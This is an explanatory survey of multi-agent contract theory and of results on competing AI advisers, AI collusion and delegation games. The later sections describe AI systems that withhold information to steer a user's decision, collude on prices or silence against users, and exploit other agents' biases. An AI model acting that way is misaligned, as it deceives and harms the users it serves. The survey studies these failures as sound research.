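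If both work, each worker gets 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.06 and the principal gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A worker who stopped would also get 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so neither gains by stopping and this is an equilibrium. If neither works, everyone gets 0. A worker who started alone would get 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.04, so this is an equilibrium too.

### Kinds of equilibrium

*Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra et al., 2025) uses four definitions of equilibrium, each broader than the last. A bonus of 0.25 illustrates them.

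- In a pure Nash equilibrium, each agent takes a definite action, and none gains by switching. Either both workers work or neither does.
- In a mixed Nash equilibrium, agents may also choose at random, independently of one another. If each worker works half the time, effort raises the other's chance of being paid as well as its own, by 0.4 on average. That is worth 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 to the worker making the effort, exactly what the effort costs, so neither gains by changing.
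- In a correlated equilibrium, a signal recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by disobeying after seeing its recommendation. For example, the workers could toss a coin and both work if it lands heads.
- In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each agent compares following every recommendation with taking one fixed action throughout. It has to choose before it sees any recommendation.

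The last two definitions coincide when each agent has two actions, but can differ when an agent has more. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, one agent can do a small task at a cost of 0.75, a large task at a cost of 8.5, or both. A second agent has one task, which costs 0.25. The reward is 10 if they do all three tasks, but only 1 if the first agent skips the large one. The principal gives the first agent 92.5% of the reward and the second about 5.6%. With 80% probability, the agents receive a signal to do all three tasks; otherwise, they receive a signal to do none.

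The first agent breaks even by following the signal. When told to do everything, it would do better by doing only the small task, which would give it 0.925 − 0.75 = 0.175, so the arrangement is not a correlated equilibrium. But doing the small task every time would give it 0.8 × 0.925 − 0.75 = −0.01, because the second agent does nothing 20% of the time. Neither agent can do better by choosing any other fixed action instead of following the signal, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It gives the principal about 0.16 on average, whereas no contract has a pure equilibrium that gives the principal anything.

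Coarse correlated equilibria matter because they describe agents that learn. If every agent's average ordinary regret approaches zero, the frequencies with which the agents play each combination of actions approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. If their average swap regret approaches zero, the frequencies approach a correlated equilibrium.

### Price of anarchy and price of stability

Worst-equilibrium welfare is the lowest total payoff, including the principal's, in any equilibrium. The price of anarchy is the best achievable total divided by the worst-equilibrium total, and the price of stability is the best achievable total divided by the best-equilibrium total. For example, a first-price auction is guaranteed to achieve at least 63.2% of the best possible welfare, so its price of anarchy is at most about 1.58.

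In the two-worker project, the best achievable total is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At a bonus of 0.2, one equilibrium achieves this and the other achieves nothing, so the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is infinite. The price of stability describes the best result the principal could get if it could choose the equilibrium, while the price of anarchy describes the worst that could happen if it couldn't.

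### Paying to remove the bad equilibrium

To rule out the equilibrium in which neither works, the principal must make it worthwhile for at least one worker to work even if the other doesn't. This requires a bonus above 0.1/0.3, or 1/3. If the principal offers each worker just over 1/3, both work, and the principal keeps about 0.27.

But the second worker needs less. Once the first is sure to work, the second raises the chance of success by 0.5, so a bonus just over 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 is enough.

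| Bonuses | Pure equilibria | Worst-equilibrium welfare | Principal's best payoff | Principal's worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | Both work; neither works | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Just over 1/3 each | Both work | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Just over 1/3 and 1/5 | Both work | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The price of anarchy is 1 for both of the higher-paying contracts, but the principal gets 0.11 more from the unequal one, so total payoff is a poor guide for a principal that wants the cheapest guarantee. The unequal contract gives the principal 0.11 less than the hoped-for 0.48, which is worth accepting unless the principal is at least 78% sure that both would work for 0.2.

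The unequal contract is also effective when the workers are learners. The first worker is better off working whatever the second does, so it accumulates regret every time it idles. To keep its regret low, it must work nearly always, and the second worker then does best by working too.

Eyal Winter published the general result in 2004. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024), lecture slides on that paper, gives an example with three agents who each have a task. An agent who makes an effort always completes the task, and one who doesn't completes it half the time. The project succeeds only if all three tasks are completed. The first agent to make an effort raises the chance of success from 1/8 to 1/4, the second raises it to 1/2 and the third to 1. If effort costs 1, the cheapest bonuses that make effort by all three agents the only equilibrium are 8, 4 and 2, or 14 in total. Equal bonuses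 would have to be 8 each, or 24 in total.

Winter proves that the cheapest way to guarantee effort pays every agent a different amount exactly when each additional agent's effort adds more than the last. Tiny differences between agents can then lead to large differences in pay. If the three agents' costs of effort are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the agent with the lowest cost gets about 8 and the one with the highest gets about 2.

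Winter's result depends on agents choosing simultaneously and without coordination. If the two workers on the original project can agree to switch together, equal bonuses of 0.2 are enough, because each gains 0.06 when both switch from idling to working. The principal can also let the second worker see what the first has done. With a bonus just over 0.2, the second worker then works if the first did and idles otherwise. The first worker knows it would get nothing by idling, so it works for any bonus above 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The principal keeps about 0.54, more than it would get even from the good equilibrium at 0.2.

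Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, argues that a firm can avoid unequal pay if it can redesign the work. In one of his examples, two consultants must produce an analysis and a report. If each takes one document, a consultant who works alone achieves nothing, so no bonus can rule out the equilibrium in which neither works. If each does half of both documents, a consultant who works alone has a 50% chance of completing the project successfully, and equal bonuses just over twice the cost of effort guarantee that both work. Hatakeyama proves that equal contributions and equal pay minimise the total bonus when the firm can choose freely among a wide range of technologies, though in practice the nature of the work often limits that choice.

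The problem can also disappear if the principal can see which agents succeeded. In *Anonymous Contracts*, Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues (2026) study agents with separate tasks, where each successful agent's payment may depend on how many others succeed. They show that such a contract can have good and bad equilibria, with no limit on the gap between them. For example, if the principal pays only when everyone succeeds, an agent has no reason to work if the others don't. A fixed payment for each success makes each agent's decision independent of the others' and leaves only one equilibrium. But paying everyone the same rate can overpay agents who would work for less.

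### The smoothness argument

Calculating every equilibrium is impractical in large games. Tim Roughgarden's smoothness framework, published in 2015, bounds the price of anarchy without calculating any equilibrium. It compares each agent's payoff with what the agent would get by switching to its part in the best overall plan.

For example, two prospectors each choose between a rich site worth 2 and a poor site worth 1. If they choose the same site, they share its value equally. Their total is highest, at 3, when one goes to the rich site and the other to the poor one. But both going to the rich site is also an equilibrium. Each then gets 1, for a total of 2, and neither would gain by moving to the poor site.

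For each possible pair of choices, the next table adds up what each prospector would get if it alone switched to its planned site. W is their total before any switch.

| First prospector | Second prospector | W | Sum of payoffs after switching separately | 3 − W/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Rich | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Rich | Poor | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1.5 |
| Poor | Rich | 3 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
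| Poor | Poor | 1 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |

The sum is never less than 3 − W/2. In an equilibrium, neither prospector gains by switching, so W is at least as large as the sum. Therefore W ≥ 3 − W/2, so W is at least 2 and the price of anarchy is at most 1.5. The equilibrium at the rich site shows that this bound is exact.

A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if the payoffs players would get by each switching alone to their part in the best outcome always add up to at least λ times the best total payoff minus μ times the current total. Every equilibrium of such a game achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best total. Here λ is 1 and μ is 1/2, so every equilibrium achieves at least 2/3 of the best total.

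The argument extends to learning agents because each agent's alternative is a fixed action that doesn't depend on what the others do. Ordinary regret measures what an agent could have gained from such an alternative. Let W now be the average total. If each prospector's average regret is at most r, then W is at least 3 − W/2 − 2r. W is therefore at least 2 − 4r/3, or 1.96 if r is 0.03. The argument would not extend this way if it relied on each agent responding to the others' exact choices.

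### From one equilibrium to all of them

Dütting and colleagues prove related results for contracts, but they measure the principal's payoff instead of the total, and they let the principal change the contract. In their model, each agent can take any combination of its own actions and receives a fixed share of the reward.

The results depend on how the agents' contributions combine:

- A reward function is submodular if an action adds less when agents have already taken more of the other actions. For example, either of two agents may produce 180 alone, while both together produce 200.
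- A reward function is XOS if it is the largest of several totals, each of which gives every action a fixed value. Suppose one worker out of ten produces 0.2, two also produce 0.2, three produce 0.3, and so on up to 1. This is the larger of two kinds of total: one counts 0.1 for every worker, and the other counts 0.2 for a single named worker and nothing for the rest. Every submodular function is XOS, but this one is not submodular, because the third worker adds more than the second.
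- A reward function is supermodular if an action adds more when agents have already taken more of the other actions. The two-worker project is an example, since the first worker adds 0.3 and the second adds 0.5.

Mixed equilibria can be better for the principal than pure ones. In the submodular example, suppose effort costs each agent 1. In the principal's best pure equilibrium, both agents work for 5% of the reward each, and the principal keeps 180. If each agent instead works 90% of the time, its effort adds 36 to the reward on average instead of 20, because the other agent sometimes doesn't work. A 1/36 share of the reward then covers each agent's cost of effort, and the principal keeps 183.6 on average.

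The lifting theorem limits this advantage. For any XOS reward function, contract and coarse correlated equilibrium, there is another contract with a pure equilibrium that gives the principal at least a fixed fraction of the same payoff. The proof finds it by scaling up the agents' shares:

1. Give each combination of actions a score, equal to its reward minus each agent's cost divided by that agent's share. The score rises whenever an agent changes its actions to its own advantage, so the combination with the highest score is a pure equilibrium.
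2. In the original equilibrium, no agent would gain by dropping out. The reward each agent adds is therefore at least its cost divided by its share, on average. With XOS rewards, these additions sum to no more than the total reward, so the average score is at least zero.
3. Doubling the shares halves the costs in the score. The original behaviour now has an average score of at least half its average reward.
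4. The highest score under the new contract is at least as large, and a combination's reward is never less than its score. The new contract therefore has a pure equilibrium with at least half the original reward.

Doubling the shares might give away the entire reward, so Dütting and colleagues sometimes scale up only some of them. If no agent has more than three-quarters of the reward, they divide the agents into two groups whose shares each add up to at most three-quarters. They keep the group that produces more, raise its shares by a sixth and pay the others nothing. The chosen group produces at least half the reward, the new equilibrium preserves at least a seventh of that, and the principal keeps at least an eighth of what remains, so it is left with at least 1/112 of its original payoff. When one agent has a larger share, other contracts leave the principal a larger fraction.

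### A guarantee for every equilibrium

The lifting theorem shows that a good pure equilibrium exists, but the same contract may also have bad ones. When rewards are submodular, the robustness theorem converts any contract with a good pure equilibrium into one where every coarse correlated equilibrium gives the principal at least a fixed fraction of the good equilibrium's payoff. The fraction in the proof is 1/224.

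Scaling is again the main tool. If the principal doubles every agent's share and adds a tiny amount to each, every coarse correlated equilibrium produces at least a quarter of the original reward. This is because if the agents produced much less, their original actions would add a lot to the reward, and at double the pay the agents would want to take those actions.

When each agent has a single costly action and rewards are submodular, Hatakeyama's results show that a slight increase in pay is enough and the principal doesn't need to double it. This is because an agent willing to work when everyone else does is even more willing when others idle. This reasoning fails when agents have several actions each. In an example from Dütting and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, one worker can use a quick method at a cost of 0.1, a thorough method at a cost of 0.24, or both. A second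 worker can check the result at a tiny cost, here set to 0.001. The project is worth 1 if it succeeds.

| First worker's method | Chance of success without a check | Chance of success with a check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 |
| Quick | 0.4375 | 0.5625 |
| Thorough | 0.75 | 1 |
| Both | 0.875 | 1 |

The best contract pays 0.32 to the first worker and 0.004 to the second. In the intended equilibrium, the first uses the thorough method, the second checks, and the principal gets 0.676. In another equilibrium, the first uses the quick method, the second doesn't check, and the principal gets only 0.296. Without a check, the first worker gets 0.04 from the quick method and nothing from the thorough one. When the first worker uses the quick method, a check raises the chance of success by only 0.125, and the second worker's expected gain from that is half of what the check costs. A slight increase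 in pay would not change either worker's choice.

Doubling both bonuses makes the thorough method best for the first worker whatever the second does, and the second worker then checks. This removes the bad equilibrium but leaves the principal with 0.352. The principal could remove it at much lower cost by doubling only the second worker's bonus and raising both bonuses very slightly, which leaves about 0.67. The scaling method gives a general guarantee, but a principal that knows the details can often do far better.

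No such guarantee is possible for all XOS rewards. In the example with ten workers, suppose effort costs each of them 0.005. If each worker gets 5% of the reward, there is an equilibrium in which all ten work and the principal gets 0.5. But there is also one in which only one works, because a second would add nothing. Dütting and colleagues prove that every contract has an equilibrium in which at most one worker works, so the principal can't guarantee itself more than 0.2. With 100 workers and correspondingly lower costs, that limit falls to 0.02, while the best equilibrium still gives 0.5.

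The two-worker project is supermodular, so the robustness theorem doesn't cover it either. The principal could guarantee itself 0.37 there because one worker alone had a reasonable chance of success, 0.3. If that chance were 0.1, a good equilibrium would still give the principal about 0.57. But getting one worker to work when the other doesn't would take a bonus of more than 1, which is more than the project is worth, so the principal couldn't guarantee itself anything.

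The table below combines these results with others from *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*. The two middle columns compare the principal's best equilibria, each under its own best contract. The number of agents is n. A reward function is subadditive if two sets of actions never produce more together than the sum of what they produce separately.

| Reward function | Gap between best mixed and best pure equilibrium | Gap between best coarse correlated and best pure equilibrium | Can one contract always keep every equilibrium within a constant factor of the best? |
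|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular | At most a constant | At most a constant | Yes |
| XOS | At most a constant | At most a constant | No |
| Subadditive | Can be of order √n | At most of order n | No |
| Supermodular, one action per agent | None | None | No |
| Supermodular, several actions per agent | None | Unbounded | No |
| Any other | Unbounded | Unbounded | No |

A small gap in the middle columns does not limit how bad the worst equilibrium can be. With one action per agent, supermodular rewards have no gap between the best equilibria, yet they can leave the principal with no guarantee.

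### How much weight to give the worst case

The constants in the theorems are too large to predict payoffs. In the submodular example with a payoff of 180, the factor of 1/224 guarantees only about 0.8, whereas doubling the shares would leave the principal with 160. Applying both theorems in succession guarantees about 1/25,000 of the best coarse correlated payoff. The theorems are more useful for showing which kinds of teamwork allow a guarantee that doesn't weaken as the team grows.

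Ratios are also misleading when the worst payoff is close to zero. If the two-worker project had a 1% chance of succeeding without any effort, the price of anarchy at a bonus of 0.2 would fall from infinity to 60, although the principal's position would hardly change. An infinite ratio may also involve little money. Dütting and colleagues use a four-agent example to prove that the gap for general rewards is unbounded. In that example, no pure equilibrium gives the principal anything, and the mixed equilibrium used for comparison gives the principal only about 0.025, from an average reward of 2.2. In such cases, the worst payoff and its difference from the best are more informative than the ratio.

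Worst-case measures also give the worst equilibrium full weight, even though it may never occur. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one agents will reach, because that depends on what they expect of each other. At a bonus of exactly 0.2, a worker gains nothing by working if the other works and loses 0.04 if the other idles, so a cautious worker would idle. At 0.25, it gains 0.025 by working if the other works and loses 0.025 if the other idles, so it should work if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to work.

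A principal that trusts its workers to coordinate could therefore offer 0.25 each and earn 0.40 if both work. Since the unequal contract guarantees about 0.37, offering 0.25 each is better only if the principal is at least 93% sure that both will work.

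## Can competition between misaligned AI systems protect the user?

In the two-worker project, the principal had to pay extra to remove a bad equilibrium. When agents compete to influence the principal's decision, their conflicting interests can sometimes remove such an equilibrium without any extra payment. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions a user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned AI system, even if every system available to her is badly aligned.

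In this model, several AI providers have information that would help the user make a decision. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which determines its system's next message from what the provider knows and the conversation so far. This commitment represents training and releasing an AI system. The user sees the rules, decides how to question the systems, updates her beliefs and takes the action that looks best to her. Each provider's payoff depends on her action and on the state of the world, but not on whether she used its system.

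### Biases that cancel

Let u be the user's payoff and Uᵢ the payoff of provider i. The theorems require non-negative weights wᵢ and a constant c such that, for every action and every state of the world,

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε.

No single provider has to share the user's aims, as long as some weighted combination of the providers' aims comes close to them.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by rival drug companies. Suppose drug 1 is right for 60% of patients and drug 2 for the rest. Two advisers, one sponsored by each drug's maker, can tell which drug a patient needs, but the doctor can't. She gets 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 otherwise. Each adviser gets the doctor's payoff plus 2 whenever she prescribes its sponsor's drug, so each does best if she prescribes that drug to everyone. But whichever drug she prescribes, one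 adviser gets the extra 2, so the average of their payoffs is the doctor's payoff plus 1. The condition therefore holds with weights of ½, c = −1 and ε = 0. The biases needn't be equally strong, because a smaller weight can offset a stronger bias.

| What the advisers reveal | Doctor | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Advisers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Only what helps drug 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
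| Everything | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The top row is what adviser 1 would choose if it were the only adviser, since the doctor prescribes drug 1 when she knows nothing. The middle row is what adviser 2 would choose if it were the only adviser. It recommends drug 2 for everyone who needs it and for as many others as it can while the doctor still has a 50% chance of being right when she follows the advice. In both cases she does no better than with no advice. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a single misaligned adviser in a more general setting, where the user guesses a series of yes-or-no facts and the adviser wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the facts are independent, the adviser's best strategy leaves her no better off than without advice. If they are related, she can gain, but by at most half of what she would have got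 without advice.

With two advisers, neither bad row is an equilibrium. Full disclosure raises the doctor's payoff by 0.4, so it also raises the advisers' average by 0.4, and at least one of them must gain. If both are silent, adviser 2 gains 1.2 by revealing everything. In the middle row, adviser 1 gains 1.2 by doing so. Once both reveal everything, neither can hide anything alone, so full disclosure is an equilibrium. If the condition holds only approximately, the change in the advisers' average can differ from the change in the user's payoff by up to 2ε, so an equilibrium may leave her that much worse off.

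### Three versions of the guarantee

This argument works only if every provider can bring about the same improvement. Otherwise, each provider might prefer the current outcome to the one it could produce itself, even though all would gain from a change made by another provider. The three theorems meet this requirement in different ways.

In the first, the user consults all the systems, and a perfectly aligned provider could teach her exactly which action is best given everyone's information. She takes that action no matter who taught it to her. Under this assumption, her payoff in any equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned provider would give her.

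The second theorem needs only a provider that could teach the user approximately what each action is worth. It assumes that she honestly reports her beliefs during the conversation. It also assumes that she chooses noisily, like the Boltzmann-rational person in reward learning, because nearly identical beliefs can lead an exact optimiser to opposite actions. Noise makes her choice probabilities change smoothly with her beliefs, but it also makes her choose worse actions, and reducing it makes her more sensitive to small errors. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and estimates accurate to 0.001, the best choice sharpness is about 13, and the guarantee still allows a loss of about 0.11 in addition to 2ε.

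The theorem also gives a number of conversation rounds sufficient for a given accuracy, provided that the user's own knowledge is less useful to her once she has the provider's information. This number is about 6 × 10²⁶ for accuracy to 0.001 in 99% of cases. The result therefore shows that exact learning isn't essential in principle, but we can conclude little from it about conversations of realistic length.

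In the third theorem, the user evaluates all the systems in advance and then uses only the one with the highest expected payoff for her. If a provider switches to the ideal conversation rule, she chooses it, and the outcome is the same whichever provider switches. The limit of 2ε now requires no assumption about how much she can learn and no noise in her choices. This is the most useful of the three results because its setting resembles that of an employer who tests several models before signing a contract with one provider.

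### Is the condition plausible?

Collina and colleagues suggest two reasons why the condition might hold. Providers' commercial interests may offset each other, as in the drug example. Or every provider may be trying to serve the user but erring in a different direction, so that the errors average out. For the second case, they prove how many independent providers are enough. With 10 actions and 10 states, their formula gives about 1,660 providers to be 95% sure that the simple average of their payoffs is within 0.05 of the user's. A well-chosen weighted combination may need far fewer.

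One test of this idea used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. A language model with one prompt represented the human, and the same model with 100 rewordings of that prompt represented the AI systems. The best non-negative combination of the 100 systems had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best individual system. In a second test, a model predicted films' average ratings in the MovieLens dataset under 100 prompts, and the reduction was 75%. Results were similar with prompts based on different ethical theories and film genres.

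In the ETHICS test, the same model served as both the human and the AI systems, so its biases were part of the target and could not count as errors. The film ratings came from real people, and there the simple average did worse than the best individual, which one would not expect if the errors were independent and averaged to zero. The fitted weights did much better, but fitting them required ratings that a user would not normally have.

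One test compared nine language models with people's answers in OpinionQA, a collection of Americans' survey responses. For 50 randomly chosen people on each of several surveys, a weighted combination of the models matched their answers better than any single model. A follow-up study, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), compared models with demographic groups instead of individuals. The hardest groups to match had errors 5–20% above the average, and the "very conservative" group was consistently the hardest among political groups. All these experiments measure average error, but the theorems require a limit on the worst error. Collina, Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a small average error is necessary for such a limit but not sufficient.

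### Biases that point the same way

If both advisers worked for the maker of drug 1, each would get 2.6 by staying silent, the most either could get, so neither would have a reason to reveal anything. The doctor would get 0.6 however many such advisers she consulted. No choice of weights would bring ε below 0.5, and the theorems guarantee her nothing when ε is 0.5.

Some evidence suggests that language models share biases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. It also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that most pairs of models had opinions that leaned in the same direction across topics, especially pairs from the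 same model family.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. If the models' errors were equally large and every pair had a correlation of 0.78, averaging any number of models would reduce the typical error by at most 12%. But the reported correlations overstate the models' shared bias because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an unforeseeable event produces the same error in every model.

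Mistakes and opinions are also different from the providers' objectives, which the theorems are about. Correlated mistakes weaken the argument that independent errors will average out, but they don't affect the argument from rival commercial interests. That argument depends more on whether every relevant interest has a provider. For example, a cheap treatment that no company sells would have no adviser with an interest in recommending it.

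### Simulated competition

Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the user selects one provider, using three payoff tables (two invented and one based on film ratings) and up to six providers. In each case they searched for the user's worst equilibrium, and separately let the providers take turns improving their offers until none could gain. The worst equilibrium never fell below the theoretical guarantee, as expected if the proof is correct. The user sometimes got exactly the guaranteed amount but usually got more, and in most cases moving from one provider to two helped her significantly.

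In these simulations, ε came partly from the equilibria, so nobody could have used it to predict the results. Because the providers were rows of numbers, and no language model or company chose a strategy, the simulations are evidence about small games and not about how deployed systems compete.

### Collusion

In equilibrium, no provider can gain by deviating alone, but providers might also act together. This is less of a danger when the condition holds exactly, because any agreement that hurts the user then lowers the weighted average of the providers' payoffs, so at least one provider loses. In the drug example, an agreement to stay silent lowers adviser 2's payoff by 1.2. Adviser 1 can't enforce the agreement by threatening to punish adviser 2 later, because adviser 2 can always get a payoff of 1.8 by revealing everything.

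A payment between the advisers could make the pact worthwhile. If adviser 1 got 6 instead of 2 for each prescription of its drug, the condition would still hold exactly, with weights of ¼ and ¾. Silence would now raise adviser 1's payoff by 2.0 and still lower adviser 2's by 1.2, so adviser 1 could pay adviser 2 any amount between those two and both would be better off. With both silent, the doctor would be back at 0.6.

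Most experiments on collusion between AI agents concern prices, where firms have a shared interest in charging customers more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two language-model agents that valued future profits priced 22% above the competitive level. The markup was 36% with three agents but only 3% with five. Giving two agents different data reduced the markup from 22% to 7%. In a small pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), collusion formed in three of five simulated markets. Replacing one of the two firms with a new agent usually ended the collusion, but only because the new agent charged even more.

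*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that high prices alone don't show collusion, because collusion depends on how the other firms would react to a price cut. Similarly, AI systems that all withhold something from the user may have an agreement or may share a bias. The user is badly served either way, but competition from a provider with a different interest is more likely to help if there is no agreement for it to join.

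### What providers and users have to know

A provider breaks a bad equilibrium by switching to the conversation rule that is best for the user. If it can reveal everything it knows, it can do this without knowing what the user wants. Otherwise it has to know her aims well enough to choose what to tell her. Providers must also take account of each other. In another example from Collina and colleagues, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose payoffs add up exactly to hers. If each lawyer plans evidence as though the other didn't exist, the judge gets a payoff of 5/3 instead of the possible 2, no more than she would get by convicting everyone without listening.

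Competition can also fail to protect users when providers serve more than one of them. In the follow-up, Collina and colleagues construct a case with two providers and two users. Each provider would like to inform one user, but cares more about keeping the other ignorant. If each provider has to offer everyone the same system, both stay silent in one equilibrium, and the users get almost nothing. If providers can tailor their systems to each user, both users get full information in every equilibrium. This guarantee requires that each provider's payoff is a sum of separate parts for each user, and that the parts concerning a user combine to match her aims. When providers know different things, the guarantee covers only the information they have in common.

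The providers' commitment is also essential. Collina and colleagues note that models without commitment may fit AI systems better as these systems start to adapt over time. Without commitment, there is always an equilibrium in which the user ignores the advice, as there was with the single biased adviser, so no guarantee could cover every equilibrium.

Finally, the user has to recognise better advice when a provider offers it. Suppose that in the selection game she can misjudge the value of any system by up to η. A provider that switches to the ideal rule is sure to win her over only if her current payoff is more than 2η below the ideal, so the guaranteed limit on her loss becomes the larger of 2ε and 2η. For the doctor, perfect advice is worth only 0.4, so the guarantee is worthless once η reaches 0.2.

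Handing the evaluation to another AI system may not help. Affonso (*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, 2026) simulated shopping agents with biases measured in real language models. Platforms learned to exploit these biases through their rankings, and sellers through their product descriptions. Although they did not coordinate, their combined harm to consumers was more than twice what it would have been if the effects of their strategies had been independent.

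## How do alignment, competence and cooperation combine when many agents act?

The example of the doctor and her competing advisers had only one decision-maker. When many people each let an AI system act for them, the systems also have to deal with one another. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies several principals who each send one agent into a shared game. Only the agents act, but each principal gets its own payoff from the outcome. An agent may fail to serve its principal, which is a problem of control, or the agents may work badly together, which is a problem of cooperation. Either problem can come from conflicting aims or from a lack of ability, so there are four quantities to measure.

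### Two cars and two routes

In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each take a passenger by the autobahn (A) or along the beachfront (B). A car gets 6 for A and 2 for B, minus a congestion penalty of 3 if both take A or 2 if both take B. The passengers' payoffs are different.

| First car | Second car | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
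|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| A | B | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| B | A | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| B | B | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to take it, for an average payoff of 3. The best reachable average is 4, when only one car takes the autobahn. The average would be 6 if both cars got their favourite outcome, but that is impossible because each does best with the autobahn to itself. Better cooperation could therefore raise the average from 3 to 4, but the cars' conflicting aims prevent it from going higher.

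Both passengers would most like the first car to take the beachfront and the second to take the autobahn, which gives them an average of 5. The cars' equilibrium gives them an average of 2.5, so the principals' average regret is 2.5.

### The four measures

To compare an agent's preferences with its principal's, Sourbut and colleagues first standardise both utility functions, much as STARC does with reward functions. They subtract a central value c from each utility function u and divide the result by its size m, which gives the normalised utility v = (u − c)/m. In the route example, c is the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs, and m is the largest distance of any payoff from that midpoint. The midpoint is 3 for everyone. The size is 1 for the first passenger, whose payoffs run from 2 to 4, and 3 for the others.

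| Normalised utility | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 0 | 1 | −0.33 | −1 |
| First passenger | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second car | 0 | −0.33 | 1 | −1 |
| Second passenger | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

**Individual alignment** is 1 minus half the distance between the normalised utilities of an agent and its principal. Here, the distance is the largest difference between their rows. Alignment is 1 when their preferences are identical and 0 when they are opposite. The first car and its passenger differ by up to 1.33, so their alignment is 0.33. The second car and its passenger differ by up to 0.33, so their alignment is 0.83.

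The largest difference is easy to calculate, but it can give a score of 0 to preferences that are not opposite. For example, (−1, 0, 1) is as far from (1, 1, −1) as from its opposite, (1, 0, −1). Sourbut and colleagues use the largest difference only for illustration. Their general theory requires a distance, such as Euclidean distance, that reaches its maximum only for opposite preferences.

**Individual capability** is how well an agent pursues its own aims, given what the others do. It equals

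(agent's payoff − its worst available payoff) / (its best available payoff − its worst).

If the other car takes the autobahn, a car gets 3 from A and 2 from B. If it takes A nine times out of ten, it averages 2.9 and scores 0.9. The score is a relative version of the δ-best response, so a car that always took B would score 0 even though it lost only 1.

**Collective alignment** compares each agent's preferences with the welfare of the whole group. The group's normalised welfare is

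μ = Σ(uᵢ − cᵢ) / Σmᵢ,

and collective alignment is 1 minus the average distance between μ and each vᵢ, with agents weighted by their size mᵢ. The two cars have the same size, so μ is the average of their rows, (0, 0.33, 0.33, −1). Each car is 0.67 from it, and their collective alignment is 0.33. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the gap between the ideal and the best reachable average is at most K times the agents' average size times 1 minus collective alignment. K converts the chosen distance into a limit on the largest single difference, so it is 1 here. The bound is 3 × 0.67 = 2, exactly the gap between 6 and 4.

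**Collective capability** is how much the agents gain by cooperating. Let w* be their best reachable average, w₀ the average in their worst equilibrium, and w_ε the worst average that their individual capabilities allow. Collective capability is C if the agents are sure to achieve at least

w_ε + C(w* − w₀).

This is 3 + C for cars that make no mistakes. The definition builds on the price of anarchy and doesn't depend on whether the agents cooperate through promises, communication or shared rules. Fully cooperative cars would split up, but the passengers' average would be 5 if the first car took the beachfront and 3 if the second did.

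### Why the measures vary independently

Sourbut and colleagues prove that when any three of their four measures are held fixed, the fourth can still take any value from 0 to 1, depending on the game. This is possible because alignment depends on the payoffs, while capability depends on how the agents play. Their alignment measure compares preferences over all outcomes, not just those that could be equilibria. The likely equilibria depend on the agents' capabilities, so if the measure covered only those outcomes, a change in competence would look like a change in alignment. The drawback is that the measure also counts disagreements about outcomes that never arise.

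The measures are independent, so a high score on one is no evidence of a high score on another. Suppose two perfectly aligned and competent agents play a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 1. Each agent does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium gives their principals 0.01 each.

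Agents with nearly identical interests can still end up with a poor outcome. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other gets 2 less. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, and their collective alignment is 0.96. But each wants to name a number just below the other's, so in the only equilibrium both name 2 and get 2, even though each would get 100 if both named 100.

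Language models can fail in the same way. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained agents on two-player social dilemmas, in which individual and collective gain conflict. The agents became greedy because each learned to maximise its own reward. The paper proposes a different training method that produces agents that still pursue their own reward but punish greedy partners. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about assistants that compete on behalf of their users.

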